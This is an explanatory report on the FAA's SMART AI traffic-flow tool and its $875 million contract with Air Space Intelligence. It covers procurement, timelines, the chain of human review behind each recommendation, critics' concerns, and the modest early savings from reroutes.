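OPB reported that Alaska says it saves "tens of thousands of hours in the air" as well as a million gallons of fuel a year. At 800 gallons an hour, a million gallons is 1,250 hours of flying. The two figures don't match even if the hours are a total since 2021 and the gallons are annual, so the fuel figure is safer to use.

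Flyways may still be a good product. At an assumed price of $2.50 a gallon, saving a million gallons of fuel a year is worth $2.5 million, before counting crew time and missed connections. Saleh told Fortune that punctuality also improved because the program could predict which routes would be crowded and avoid them. Perhaps the best evidence is that Alaska, which can check its own fuel bills, renewed the agreement after four years.

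ASI now also works with Delta Air Lines, United Airlines, the US Army and the US Air Force. Its early investors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Bloomberg Beta, a fund backed by the owner of Bloomberg News, according to Bloomberg's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool*. The company claims that Flyways already manages more than 40% of US air traffic, as Jack Daleo noted in June 2026 in *FAA Reportedly Snubs Palantir, Thales for AI-Based Air Traffic Management*. Flyways makes suggestions to dispatchers rather than managing traffic itself, so the figure is more plausible as the share of flights operated by airlines that use it.

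### From one airline to all of them

OPB reported that skeptics wonder whether technology that helps airline dispatchers can scale up to all US airspace. Part of it probably can, because a forecast good enough for one airline is already largely a forecast of national traffic. To warn an Alaska Airlines dispatcher that a route will be crowded at six, Flyways has to predict where everyone else's aircraft will be, and Alaska operates only about 3% of the flights that the FAA handles each day.

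Airlines and the FAA have different choices to make with the forecast. An airline's dispatcher takes the other flights as given and looks for a gap between them. In the Jacksonville example, the sector next to the storm had room for two more flights. A program that advised one airline could succeed by sending two of its flights through that gap so that neither had to wait. The FAA has to decide which two of the 14 flights get the gap and which ones wait on the ground. Alaska's dispatchers never had to make that decision, so the airline's experience offers little guidance on it.

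An Alaska Airlines dispatcher who rejected a suggestion also affected no one else, since the flight just kept its old route and perhaps burned some extra fuel. But when the FAA's Command Center spares one airline's flight a delay, another airline's flight has to wait. Airlines had discussed SMART with the FAA for months before the award, and they worried privately about how the agency would decide which flights to move, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul*. The FAA already makes such decisions in a cruder way. In April 2026 it ordered airlines at Chicago O'Hare to cut 300 daily flights, and in June it extended flight cuts at Newark and other New York-area airports.

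SMART is also meant to plan further ahead than Flyways, which dispatchers use for flights that are about to leave or already in the air. Frank Matus of Thales, one of the competing companies, told Daleo in April that the FAA's vision was for SMART to predict conditions from six months ahead down to a few hours before a flight. Storms can't be usefully forecast six months ahead, so at that range the program can only compare schedules with normal capacity and typical weather. The FAA started with work closer to what ASI already knew. Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* that the first deployment, in September, concentrated on same-day delays.

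The FAA answered the skeptics by saying it had seen working prototypes. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told an industry conference on 28 May that all three competitors had built digital twins, simulations that copy a real system and run on its data. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) quotes him as saying that they represented the airspace at "about a 96% confidence level". This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it refers to. For example, if 4% of sectors are overloaded in a given quarter hour, a program that always predicts "no overload" is right 96% of the time but useless to a planner.

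Airlines pad their schedules, allowing more time for a trip than it should need, so that flights still arrive on time despite routine delays. Bedford said that if the FAA could remove the conflicts from a month's schedule in advance and airlines could drop this padding, they would save about $1 billion a month in crew, fuel and maintenance costs.

The FAA handled about 9.8 million scheduled flights in fiscal 2024, or 820,000 a month, so saving $1 billion a month would mean saving about $1,220 per flight. US airlines say each minute of operating time costs them roughly $100, so every scheduled flight would have to become 12 minutes shorter. The Alaska trial saved about one minute per mainline flight. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Bedford, because padding includes queues on taxiways and in the air that no airline can remove alone. But much of it also covers storms, which software can't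 remove.

The airlines publicly supported the purchase. Chris Sununu, who heads their trade group, Airlines for America, said in the FAA's award announcement that people had talked about a program of this kind for decades. He also said airlines were coordinating closely with the agency on routes and capacity. They have good reason to coordinate because they privately worry about whose flights would move.

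### Two purchases that became one

The FAA had been planning to buy part of what ASI now supplies long before SMART was publicly known. The Traffic Flow Management System, which forecasts demand for sectors and airports, is decades old and has become hard to maintain. The FAA surveyed the market for a successor, which it called Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), in November 2020, June 2022 and August 2023. The 2024 FAA Reauthorization law required the agency to modernize in this area.

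In September 2025, the FAA (2025) announced a "vendor challenge" for FMDS, a streamlined purchasing process meant to get the work done as fast as possible. The FAA's (2025) notice to companies set a response deadline of 10 October, 16 days after the announcement. The September 2025 version of the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* still described FMDS as a replacement with the same scope as the old system's requirements, and gave an expected timeline of five years for the change.

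SMART became public on 17 April 2026, when The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the FAA was "quietly developing" an AI tool for air traffic management. Its sources said that Bedford was personally leading the project and that the agency had brought in three companies to compete. The three were ASI, by far the least known; Palantir, an American data analysis company with large government contracts; and Thales, a French aerospace and defense group that already makes air traffic control systems.

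Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy alluded to the project at a public event the same day. He said that controllers who now see a potential conflict 15 minutes ahead would learn of it an hour and a half or two hours ahead, and could change one aircraft's path slightly. This made SMART sound like a tool for keeping aircraft apart rather than for planning traffic, and the confusion may have caused some of the early public alarm about AI in air traffic control. Duffy and Bedford formally presented SMART at an event in Washington a few days later.

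The rest of the competition took about two months. On 13 June, The Air Current reported that ASI was likely to win, and on 22 June the FAA announced the award. The announcement describes what the software should do, but doesn't explain why ASI's version was better than the other two. In it, Buckendorf called the software "commercially proven technology" that already helps major airlines. Thales also had long experience, in its case with air traffic control itself, so ASI probably didn't win because of commercial use alone.

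### What the $875 million buys

ASI received a single 12-year, $875 million contract for both FMDS and SMART, Bill Carey reported in *FAA Awards ATM Software Contract To Boston Firm*. News stories often attach the sum to SMART alone, which overstates its price. FMDS replaces a system the Command Center relies on every day, and the FAA would have had to pay for a replacement even without SMART.

FMDS will collect flight plans, airline schedules and aircraft positions, estimate traffic and capacity, and let Command Center managers adjust flights. SMART, which the FAA calls "an enhancement within FMDS", will use that data. According to the June 2026 version of the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, FMDS will also combine several screens into one display, end duplicate typing and switch to backups faster. These ordinary improvements to an old computer system may matter a good deal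 to its users.

An FAA official told reporters that the total cost of the contract was $875 million, according to Bloomberg. That averages $73 million a year, though spending will probably be higher in the years when ASI is building and installing the systems. The total may also be a ceiling that includes options the agency never uses, which is common in long federal contracts. The award announcement doesn't mention options or annual amounts. It also doesn't divide the money between the two systems, so nobody outside the FAA and ASI can calculate what SMART costs or compare that cost with the fuel it saves.

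It is also unclear which budget the money will come from. In July 2025, Congress provided $12.5 billion to modernize air traffic control, and Nextgov's *FAA awards software and AI contract* describes the ASI contract as part of that effort. The whole contract would be 7% of the sum, but the spending plan has no line for SMART or FMDS. OpenOMB's *Facilities and Equipment*, which reproduces the plan from the White House budget office, lists almost $4 billion for telecommunications, $1 billion for radar, and a dozen smaller items, including $145 million for NextGen, the FAA's previous modernization program. The NextGen money might cover some work on traffic flow systems, but nothing in the plan connects it to ASI. A further $6 billion is for fiscal 2027, with no breakdown by project.

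The 2025 money can't easily cover a 12-year contract, because the account is open to new commitments only through fiscal 2029 and the contract runs until about 2038. Later payments will probably have to come from the FAA's regular budget for facilities and equipment. The agency requested $4 billion for that budget for 2027, and the contract's average of about $73 million a year would be less than 2% of it. The overview in the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* doesn't mention SMART or FMDS, though it lists several other software projects, including $100 million toward a common platform to replace ERAM and STARS, the systems on controllers' screens.

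ASI's work will have to compete with those other projects for money. The FAA called the $12.5 billion a "down payment" and in December 2025 said it needed another $20 billion. The Next Web's *Palantir, Thales, and a startup are competing* (2026) adds the two figures to get $32.5 billion for the whole program. By June 2026, Reuters was reporting a request for another $10 billion.

### The timetable and its critics

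When the FAA announced the award, it planned to start using SMART in the fall of 2026. An FAA official told Will Guisbond of The Air Current that this first stage would be "operational validation", with full implementation by the end of 2028. ASI expected both systems to be in place within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2028 at the latest. Both schedules are much shorter than the five years the FAA had allowed for FMDS alone in September 2025. The FAA's deadline falls just before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Duffy has promised to finish the wider modernization by then.

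SMART has moved faster than that schedule required. The FAA began using it on 21 September, 13 weeks after the award, and announced its extension to all 22 en route centers seven weeks later, in November. Daleo had reported in September that the agency planned to expand gradually across the country by 2027. The full transition under the contract, which includes replacing the old traffic flow system, isn't due until the end of 2028.

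The SMART half of the purchase looks more rushed than the FMDS half. FMDS took five and a half years from the first market survey to the award, while SMART went from public disclosure to operational use in just over five months. Most of the criticism is about SMART. Reuters reported that some airlines privately doubted the FAA could have it ready by the fall, and Daleo reported that people in the industry were concerned it was not yet mature. In October, 23 House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog agency to review it, according to Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*.

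Vincent Bianco, a former FAA air traffic manager, made a more detailed argument about speed in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*. The article appeared in May 2026, before the award, as the first part of a series in Leeham News, an aviation publication. Bianco does not object to AI in aviation. He points out that the FAA has already approved ACAS X, a collision avoidance system whose developers used a computer to work out its rules. If two aircraft are about to collide, ACAS X tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot follows that instruction even if a controller has given a different one.

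According to Bianco, people accepted ACAS X without much controversy because its developers did the work properly. They limited it to the last moments before a collision, when everything else had failed, and were open about its inability to detect aircraft without transponders. They also spent years on simulation, flight tests and technical standards. Bianco contrasts the 15 years from research to deployment with a "four-month timeline", about the time between the planned choice of a SMART vendor at the end of May and first use in September.

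Fifteen years is too strict a standard for SMART. A wrong instruction from ACAS X could cause a collision within seconds, leaving the pilot no time to question it, whereas planners usually have hours to reject a wrong recommendation from SMART. Bianco's other points apply more directly. Planners need to know which situations SMART handles badly, just as pilots know that ACAS X can't detect an aircraft without a transponder, and learning this takes time and varied weather.

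ASI and the FAA reply that work on the underlying software began well before April 2026. When SMART went into use, airlines had been flying routes from Flyways for more than five years, and Alaska and ASI had worked together for about two years before that. This history is a good answer to the concern that ASI wrote its forecasting software in a few months. It is also a reasonable answer to concerns about same-day rerouting, which is close to what dispatchers already do with Flyways.

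It doesn't cover the parts that were new in 2026. ASI had to connect its software to the FAA's own data and procedures, and the FAA had to teach its staff to use recommendations that affect competing airlines. Alaska's dispatchers tried Flyways for six months on a small part of the airline's schedule before the airline adopted it, while the FAA's first stage, around Washington, lasted seven weeks.

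Bianco says labor representatives helped develop the standards for ACAS X, along with manufacturers, airlines and regulators. With SMART, the airlines were closely involved, while the controllers' union told Daleo that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing the system.

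## How SMART turns data into a recommendation

A recommendation from SMART passes through three groups of FAA staff before it changes a flight. Specialists near Washington examine it, the Command Center sends it to the affected facilities, and managers there accept or reject it. The FAA has described this review process fairly clearly but has published much less about the software that produces the recommendations.

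### One recommendation, step by step

The imaginary evening flight from Miami to Reagan National is due in a Jacksonville sector just after six, along with 13 others, and a storm will probably leave room for only ten. The details below are also imaginary, but the steps follow the order given in published accounts.

At noon, SMART already has much of the data it needs. Schedules, flight plans and traffic volumes indicate demand, while weather, airport conditions and controller staffing indicate capacity. Airlines publish schedules months ahead, but dispatchers usually file flight plans only hours before departure, and an aircraft's position changes every second. If the Miami dispatcher hasn't filed a plan by noon, SMART has to assume a route, probably the usual one up the coast. The FAA's fact sheet doesn't list the 200 data streams, which makes the number hard to interpret, since 50 weather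 radars could count as 50 streams or as one.

SMART compares the expected traffic with the capacity of each sector and finds 14 flights in a sector that can handle ten. It then has to find changes that remove the excess, which is the optimization problem from the worked example. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that SMART can recommend schedule changes, routes and arrival order. In the example, it recommends sending the Miami flight through the neighboring sector, which adds six minutes.

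The specialists see this recommendation first. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that the specialists work as a team at a single site near Washington. They have to validate each recommendation before it goes further, though the published accounts don't explain what this involves. For the Miami flight, a specialist might check whether other forecasts also show the storm, whether the neighboring sector has room, and whether the new route crosses airspace the military is using.

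Next, the Command Center can see whether the recommendation clashes with anything else it is doing, such as an airspace flow program for the same storm. If it doesn't, the Command Center sends the recommendation to Jacksonville and any other center on the new route.

Accounts differ slightly on who decides there. Ryan reports that local management does, while Ortutay and Funk write that the Command Center relays recommendations to controllers for consideration. Management is more likely to make a decision at noon about traffic at six, because controllers are busy with the aircraft already in their sectors. This also fits the account of ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, who told NPR in October that SMART was designed for traffic managers and that the human operator decides whether to take its advice.

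None of these reports explains what happens if Jacksonville accepts the new route and a neighboring center refuses it. The Command Center has final responsibility for restricting traffic flow, so it could presumably order its own restriction after a center turned down SMART's recommendation. Local managers can therefore reject the software's advice, but they may still have to accept a delay or reroute.

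If everyone agrees by one o'clock, the dispatcher files the new route and adds the fuel it needs, and the flight leaves Miami cleared to fly it. Controllers then keep the aircraft separated from others as they would have on the coastal route. If the storm grows, they can reroute the flight again.

Each handover between offices uses up some of the warning time SMART provides. This delay hardly matters well before departure, but it could matter a great deal once the flight is in the air. If a recommendation takes 15 minutes to move between offices, an aircraft flying eight nautical miles a minute covers 120 nautical miles in that time and may have passed the point where it should have turned.

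### Where the airlines come in

Airlines take part at both ends of the process that turns data into a recommendation. They supply the schedules and flight plans. In the current traffic flow system, they can also send the FAA data from the airport surface, which helps it predict when each aircraft will depart.

SMART also lets airlines see some of what the FAA's planners see, giving both sides a shared view of the airspace. FMDS, the larger system in the same contract, should go further. In its *SWIFT Focus Group Afternoon Session* slides, the FAA told airlines that they would get the same browser-based FMDS application as its own traffic managers, with some features disabled.

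People still do much of this planning by talking. Before a winter storm in January 2026, the FAA (2026) said its Command Center was holding planning calls with airlines and airports, and airline representatives had seats in the building. An airline that dislikes a SMART reroute can therefore object quickly, but the FAA hasn't made clear whether airlines hear of the recommendation before or after the local managers decide.

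FMDS should also make it easier for dispatchers to respond to a reroute. The slides list one service that lets an airline swap places among its own flights and another that lets it submit alternative routes. Through the second, Miami's dispatcher could tell the FAA in advance that the airline prefers the coastal route but would rather take the detour than wait more than six minutes. The FAA could then choose a plan using the airline's costs instead of guessing them.

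### Schedule changes and reroutes

SMART recommends schedule changes days or weeks before a flight. For example, next Tuesday's schedules might bring 24 flights to Dulles between 5:00 and 5:15 p.m., when the airport can land 20, and 12 more in the next 15 minutes. If the flights arrived evenly spaced within each period, about 30 would wait for a runway, for a combined 45 minutes. Moving four of the early arrivals into the second period would eliminate the wait. Passengers would learn their new times days ahead, and planes wouldn't burn fuel waiting to land.

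The chain through the Command Center and local managers doesn't really fit this kind of advice, because the airline sets the schedule. At most airports, the FAA can ask an airline to move a flight but can't simply order the change. One exception is Chicago O'Hare, where the FAA has extended its limits on scheduled flights through October 2027. Elsewhere, SMART can show four airlines that they would all gain if one moved a flight, but each can wait for another to do it.

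Reroutes on the day of a flight are easier to arrange than schedule changes. Ortutay and Funk report that SMART's recommendations cut 42 minutes from one flight from Tampa to Dallas. Slashdot also mentions a faster route for a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth. The FAA did not identify that flight, and it may be the same one. The early results the FAA has released, including these, are about reroutes, so they show little about whether airlines will change their schedules in response to SMART's recommendations.

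The FAA thinks SMART can find shorter routes partly because its usual way of avoiding storms is crude. The FAA blocks off large rectangles of airspace, but storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could fly through safely. SMART is meant to show how weather will affect traffic over time, so that planners can use those gaps and reopen blocked airspace sooner.

Simple geometry shows what this could save. Say a flight has 600 nautical miles to go and a storm blocks a rectangle of airspace halfway along, with its nearest edge 100 miles to one side of the route. If the flight heads straight for that edge from the start and then straight to its destination, the detour adds about 32 miles, or four minutes. If it turns only 50 miles before the storm, the detour adds 78 miles, or nearly ten minutes. If the edge were only 30 miles to the side, the detour would add less than half a minute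 with an early turn and just over one minute with a late one.

So better weather information can save time in two ways, by finding the gap and by allowing an early turn. The gap saves more time in this example, but it is riskier to rely on. Pilots normally stay at least 20 miles from a severe thunderstorm, so a gap between two of them has to be about 40 miles wide. If the gap narrows while flights are on their way, controllers have to turn them all at short notice.

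### How far ahead it forecasts

Published figures for how far ahead SMART works range from two hours to six months. They differ mostly because they date from different times and describe different tasks.

The shortest figure is two hours, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy mentioned in April 2026 when talking about conflicts between aircraft, according to The Air Current. AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* took this to mean that the tool would also alert controllers earlier when aircraft were too close. Controllers' own equipment handles such alerts, and the FAA's later descriptions of SMART don't include them.

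The longest reported lead time is six months, which Daleo attributes to Frank Matus of Thales in *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*. When the FAA awarded the contract in June, it described finding delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance", but it was referring to FMDS and SMART together. On its page about FMDS alone, the FAA promised only "hours". At the launch, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that staff could consider changes "hours or days in advance".

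| Range | Source | Date | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 hours | Duffy | April 2026 | Small changes to one aircraft's path |
| Hours to 6 months | Matus | April 2026 | Everything the FAA hoped SMART would do |
| Hours | FAA, on FMDS | June 2026 | Predicting congestion on the day |
| Days to months | FAA, on FMDS and SMART | June 2026 | Finding delays and spare airspace early |
| Hours or days | Ryan | September 2026 | Changing times and routes before departure |

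The September figure is the best guide to the tool now in use because it is the most recent and describes software the FAA had started to operate rather than software it wanted to buy. Even "days" may overstate the range of the early work, which concentrated on same-day delays. The longer ranges are plausible as goals for schedule planning.

A single accuracy score across this range would be useless to a planner. It would average fairly easy forecasts, such as tomorrow's scheduled arrivals at Dulles, with ones that are close to impossible, such as which Jacksonville sector a storm will close tomorrow evening.

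### The first focus on high altitudes

In June, Steve Fulton, a senior certification advisor and technical pilot at the FAA, said that SMART's first operational demonstration would focus on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. In *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*, Daleo cites Aviation Week for the remark. He doesn't give Fulton's reason for this focus, but there are several likely ones.

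Many centers divide their airspace into low and high sectors at about this height, so it is a convenient boundary. Nearly all the traffic above it is jets, most of them cruising on filed routes. Aircraft above 18,000 feet over the United States normally have to fly under instrument rules, so the FAA has a flight plan for each one. Lower down, aircraft climb, descend and line up for runways, and some small planes fly without a flight plan. A program that predicts where aircraft will be should do better in the high sectors, where there is also usually more time to correct a mistaken route.

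Starting at high altitudes also limits what SMART can fix. Many delays begin at runways, so a flight with a perfect route at 35,000 feet can still have to wait to land. Some short flights by propeller aircraft never reach 24,000 feet.

This focus fits the launch around three Washington airports if SMART was planning the high-altitude part of flights to and from them. It is less clear whether the limit still applies. Neither Ryan nor Ortutay and Funk mention an altitude in their reports on the November expansion, and the 22 centers control a lot of airspace below 24,000 feet. Using SMART to recommend an order of arrivals also suggests that the FAA wants it to help at lower altitudes. The order can matter because a small aircraft must stay farther behind a large jet than behind another small aircraft, to avoid the jet's wake.

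### What FMDS does and what SMART adds

Once both systems are complete, FMDS would store the Miami flight's plan and estimate the traffic in the Jacksonville sector, and SMART would use that data to suggest the detour. If managers preferred to hold flights on the ground, FMDS would assign each a new departure time and notify the airlines.

The FAA's own descriptions separate the roles of FMDS and SMART less clearly. In its June announcement, the agency credited FMDS with rerouting flights around severe weather and SMART with coordinating schedules and flight paths before departure. By November, it was crediting SMART with 180 reroutes.

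The most likely explanation is that SMART arrived first. The old Traffic Flow Management System is still in service, so for now SMART presumably runs on data from that system and ASI's existing feeds. The fact sheet supports this, since it describes SMART as enhancing the FAA's existing systems.

The boundary between SMART and FMDS has also moved. The FAA's *FMDS Overview for CDM Community* (2022) says the first version of FMDS would reproduce the old system's functions and include some upgrades already planned, with new functions following in smaller, more frequent releases. By June 2026 the agency was advertising "real-time predictive modeling" as part of FMDS. Much of what makes SMART sound new may therefore end up in FMDS, the other half of the contract.

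The difference matters most when a system fails. Planners would lose advice if SMART failed, but once FMDS has replaced the old system, its failure would take away their main means of seeing national demand and assigning delays. The 2022 slides rated the performance of the old system, which has its core in Atlantic City and a backup in Oklahoma City, as "marginal", especially at peak load. FMDS has to be more reliable than that, however good SMART's recommendations are.

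### What the FAA has disclosed about the AI

The FAA has disclosed SMART's inputs and outputs, but very little about how it gets from one to the other. Its fact sheet describes a cloud-based platform that uses AI to analyze schedules, weather, capacity and "operational constraints", predict traffic, and update its recommendations through the day. Buckendorf told NPR that "the AI does the math", which could describe almost any method.

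Neither the fact sheet nor the June announcement identifies the type of model SMART uses or describes the data ASI trained its models on. SMART could combine machine learning for the forecasts with a conventional optimizer for the recommendations, as much of the research in this field does, or it could work differently. Records from Flyways would be an obvious source of training data, but they come from airlines' decisions about their own flights.

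The two documents also give no error rate for SMART's forecasts of traffic, capacity or delay, however far ahead they look. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford's 96% figure came before the award and applied to all three bidders' simulations. To judge SMART, an outsider would need to know, for example, how often the sector overloads it predicted three hours ahead would have happened if no one had acted, and how many overloads it missed. It would also help to know what share of its recommendations the specialists reject.

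These documents also don't state whether SMART includes a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. SMART's job doesn't require one, because a forecast of 14 flights is a number and a route is a list of points. But a language model could help with supporting tasks, such as reading written notices about closed runways, explaining a recommendation in plain English or letting a planner type questions.

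### Whether it could "hallucinate"

In their October letter to the Government Accountability Office, House Democrats warned that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". The term "hallucinate" comes from language models, which write text that is likely to follow the text before it but may be false. If someone asks such a model why Jacksonville is restricting traffic, it may invent a radar failure and describe it as fluently as a real one.

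A forecasting model turns inputs into numbers, such as 14 flights in a quarter hour, so it doesn't hallucinate in that sense and can't make up a radar failure. It can still be badly wrong if a weather feed stops updating while the screen keeps showing the last values, or if a storm behaves unlike any in the training data. Its forecasts may also greatly understate the uncertainty, as the airport capacity forecasts by Wu and colleagues did.

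These two kinds of error need different checks. If SMART invents a radar failure, a specialist can catch the error by calling Jacksonville. Nobody can check a six o'clock forecast at noon, but the FAA can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened and learn how far to trust the next one. A successful recommendation makes this comparison harder because it prevents the overload that SMART predicted. If SMART predicts 14 flights and planners reroute four of them, ten arrive, and nobody can observe whether all 14 would have come.

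Software that searches for the best plan also tends to favor options whose forecasts are too optimistic. For example, a program might compare ten detours, each through a sector that will be full, with ten flights. If the forecasts are right on average but typically miss by two flights in either direction, the lowest of the ten will be about seven. The program will then recommend that detour as having room for three more flights when it has room for none. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Designers can correct for it by treating unusually good options with suspicion, but the FAA hasn't said whether ASI does so.

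The lawmakers' worry is therefore only partly justified. SMART is unlikely to invent facts if it has no language model, and if it has one, the danger depends on whether that model's output can affect a recommendation or only explains it. In either case, SMART could produce a confident and precise recommendation that is wrong. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, made a more useful demand when he told Ortutay and Funk that there must be a way "to verify and validate what it's doing".

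### How bad advice could still do harm

The FAA describes SMART as separate from ERAM and STARS, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are. The agency said at the launch that SMART can't replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, expected it to have no safety-critical role in separating aircraft, according to FLYING's *Get SMART* (2026). By these accounts, SMART can't move an aircraft's symbol on a controller's screen, switch off a collision warning or send a pilot an instruction, so a wrong forecast can't by itself put two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude.

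The separation is only partial, though. Planning systems need aircraft positions, which come from radar and other tracking equipment. Traffic managers can already send some reroutes electronically from the old traffic flow system to ERAM, where a controller decides whether to issue them. FMDS will probably inherit this function, but the FAA hasn't published how SMART's recommendations will connect to it. The important protection is that a person has to approve a change before a pilot receives it.

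A bad recommendation would cause harm by putting too many aircraft in a sector. In the Jacksonville example, the neighboring sector is forecast to have room for two more flights. Suppose the forecast is wrong and the sector is already full. The two rerouted flights put it two over its limit, and its controllers learn this perhaps 20 minutes ahead instead of several hours. They can split the sector if another controller is free. Otherwise they can refuse some of the traffic, which leaves aircraft circling near the storm they were supposed to avoid.

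Controllers can manage two extra flights, but a wide storm affects dozens, and the same apparently open route may suit many of them. If SMART recommends that route to several centers at once, the traffic converges on a few controllers, who then have more pilots to talk to and less time to notice a mistake. This reduces the safety margin that flow management is meant to protect, though a collision is still unlikely because the controllers have their own screens and warnings.

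Three groups of people check each recommendation, but even careful checkers may miss an error if they all rely on the same forecast. When the airlines and the FAA used different forecasts, disagreements were a nuisance, but they also warned both sides that one of them might be wrong. Sharing one forecast removes some of those warnings. ASI also supplies Flyways to several large airlines, so a dispatcher's software could contain the same mistake as the FAA's.

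Jacksonville's traffic managers are the most promising check on SMART because they know things that may not be in any of the 200 data streams, such as which controller is still learning a sector or how pilots have been reacting to the weather for the past hour. Their right to refuse a recommendation is most valuable when they use that knowledge rather than just rechecking SMART's forecast.

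## The Washington trial, the national expansion and the reported savings

The FAA began using SMART for flights at the three Washington airports on 21 September 2026, added the Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami regions in October, and announced the extension to all 22 en route centers on 10 November. By then the tool had helped reroute 180 flights. On average, each one saved 10 minutes and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel, according to the FAA. These figures are plausible, but the FAA hasn't published how it calculated them, and they cover too few flights to show whether SMART reduces delays overall.

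### Why Washington came first

The public had little warning of the launch. The Wall Street Journal reported it on 17 September, and a day later neither the FAA nor ASI had announced it, according to Airways' *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment*. In May, however, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had said he hoped for a "soft test" in September and expected the tool to be operational before the end of the year, according to CAPA's *FAA hoping to test SMART system in Sep-2026* (2026).

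The Journal described the Washington area as one of the country's busiest corridors. *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports* (Kavi and Demirjian, 2026) also mentions the congestion, along with the scrutiny that followed after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National in January 2025, killing 67 people. A planning tool would not have prevented that collision, but the accident may help explain why the FAA wanted to show an improvement in Washington first.

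The FAA probably also had practical reasons for starting in Washington. The three airports are close together and share the airspace around them, so a change to one airport's traffic can affect the other two. The specialists who review SMART's recommendations also work nearby. But Washington in the fall was a fairly easy first test of the software. Thunderstorms are most common there in summer, so a launch in late September missed most of the weather that SMART should be best at handling.

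Officials promised large benefits from SMART, although they were introducing it cautiously. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it would "slash those frustrating delays", reduce stress on controllers and lower travel prices, Ryan reported at the launch. Bedford had told Reuters that the tool would be "transformational", according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*.

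### What the airlines wanted to know

Three days before the launch, Politico reported that airlines still could not find out whether controllers themselves would use SMART's AI, whether airline staff would need training or whether an airline could opt out, even though the FAA and the airlines had met almost weekly for about three months. One industry official told Politico that people had been "freaking out". Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026) summarizes the report.

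Their main fear was that the FAA would use SMART to cancel or reschedule flights to relieve bottlenecks. They had some reason to think so. According to Airways, Reuters had reported that the agency planned to use the tool first to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather. On 15 September, Bedford told a House subcommittee that SMART would work by "adjusting departure times, routes, and timing at designated points enroute", which left unclear who would make those adjustments.

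The alarm eased after FAA officials told the industry that they would at first limit SMART to suggesting alternative routes through the agency's existing channels. The flights the FAA has counted since then are reroutes, which fits that description.

Some confusion remained after the launch about whether controllers used SMART. Klawans (2026) wrote in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* that control towers were already using the tool, although it advises people who plan traffic.

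Airlines worried privately about whose flights would move, but they were more positive in public. Their trade group, Airlines for America, had welcomed the contract in June, and Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, later said early indications showed SMART's "massive potential". Delta is a customer of ASI, so it knew the company's software better than many airlines did.

In Atlanta, at least, airlines can decline a reroute, which the FAA sends them once its local facilities have accepted the recommendation, according to *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026). An airline loses little by declining if the new route is just a shortcut. If the alternative is a delay on the ground, an airline that declines the new route must accept the delay.

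### From three airports to 22 centers

The October step was sensible because the Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami centers adjoin the Washington center's airspace or one another's, and together the four cover most of the Southeast. By the end of October, the imaginary evening flight from Miami to Reagan National would have been inside SMART's area for its whole journey. Florida, where the FAA runs most of its airspace flow programs, also has far more weather to test the software on.

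On 10 November the agency expanded the area in which planners could use SMART without changing how they used it. Recommendations still pass through the same three groups of staff, as Pope describes. Planners can now use SMART for a flight from Chicago to Seattle as well as one from Miami to Washington. Traffic managers at 22 centers now have to judge SMART's advice, up from about four centers.

Kavi and Demirjian reported in September that the FAA expected to deploy the system nationwide by 2028. SMART now covers the whole country, so in that sense the agency has met its goal two years early. But most of what the FAA bought is still to come. ASI has to finish FMDS, and the FAA has to show that SMART can help resolve conflicts between airlines' schedules days or weeks ahead, the planned use that goes furthest beyond existing practice.

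SMART can cover all 22 centers and still change only a few dozen routes a day, so "nationwide" doesn't indicate how many flights it affects.

### What 180 reroutes add up to

SMART helped reroute an average of 3.6 flights a day in the 50 days between its launch and the November announcement. At 10 minutes and 80 gallons per flight, the total saving was 30 hours of flying and about 14,400 gallons of fuel. Alaska Airlines reports saving that much fuel with Flyways roughly every five days.

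If traffic was similar to 2025, the FAA handled about 2.3 million flights in those 50 days, and SMART changed the route of one in 13,000. If all 180 flights used the three Washington airports, which together have a little over 2,000 takeoffs and landings a day, SMART changed the route of fewer than one in 500 flights there. SMART saved about 36 minutes a day, while the delays that the air traffic system imposed on flights in 2025 averaged about 63,000 minutes a day.

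At roughly $100 a minute, the 30 hours were worth about $180,000 to the airlines. ASI's contract averages about $200,000 a day, but comparing the two figures is a poor guide to whether SMART is worth the money, since the contract also pays for FMDS and had barely begun. At $1,000 saved per flight, SMART would have to reroute 200 flights a day to match the average cost of the whole contract, which is only 0.4% of the flights the FAA handles. The savings would go to airlines and their passengers, though, while the government paid for the contract.

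Two hundred a day is probably achievable when the weather is bad. Delta told Hurt that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of SMART's 58 recommendations on 4 November. On calm days there may be little worth changing. The average saving would also tend to shrink as planners moved from the obvious cases to marginal ones.

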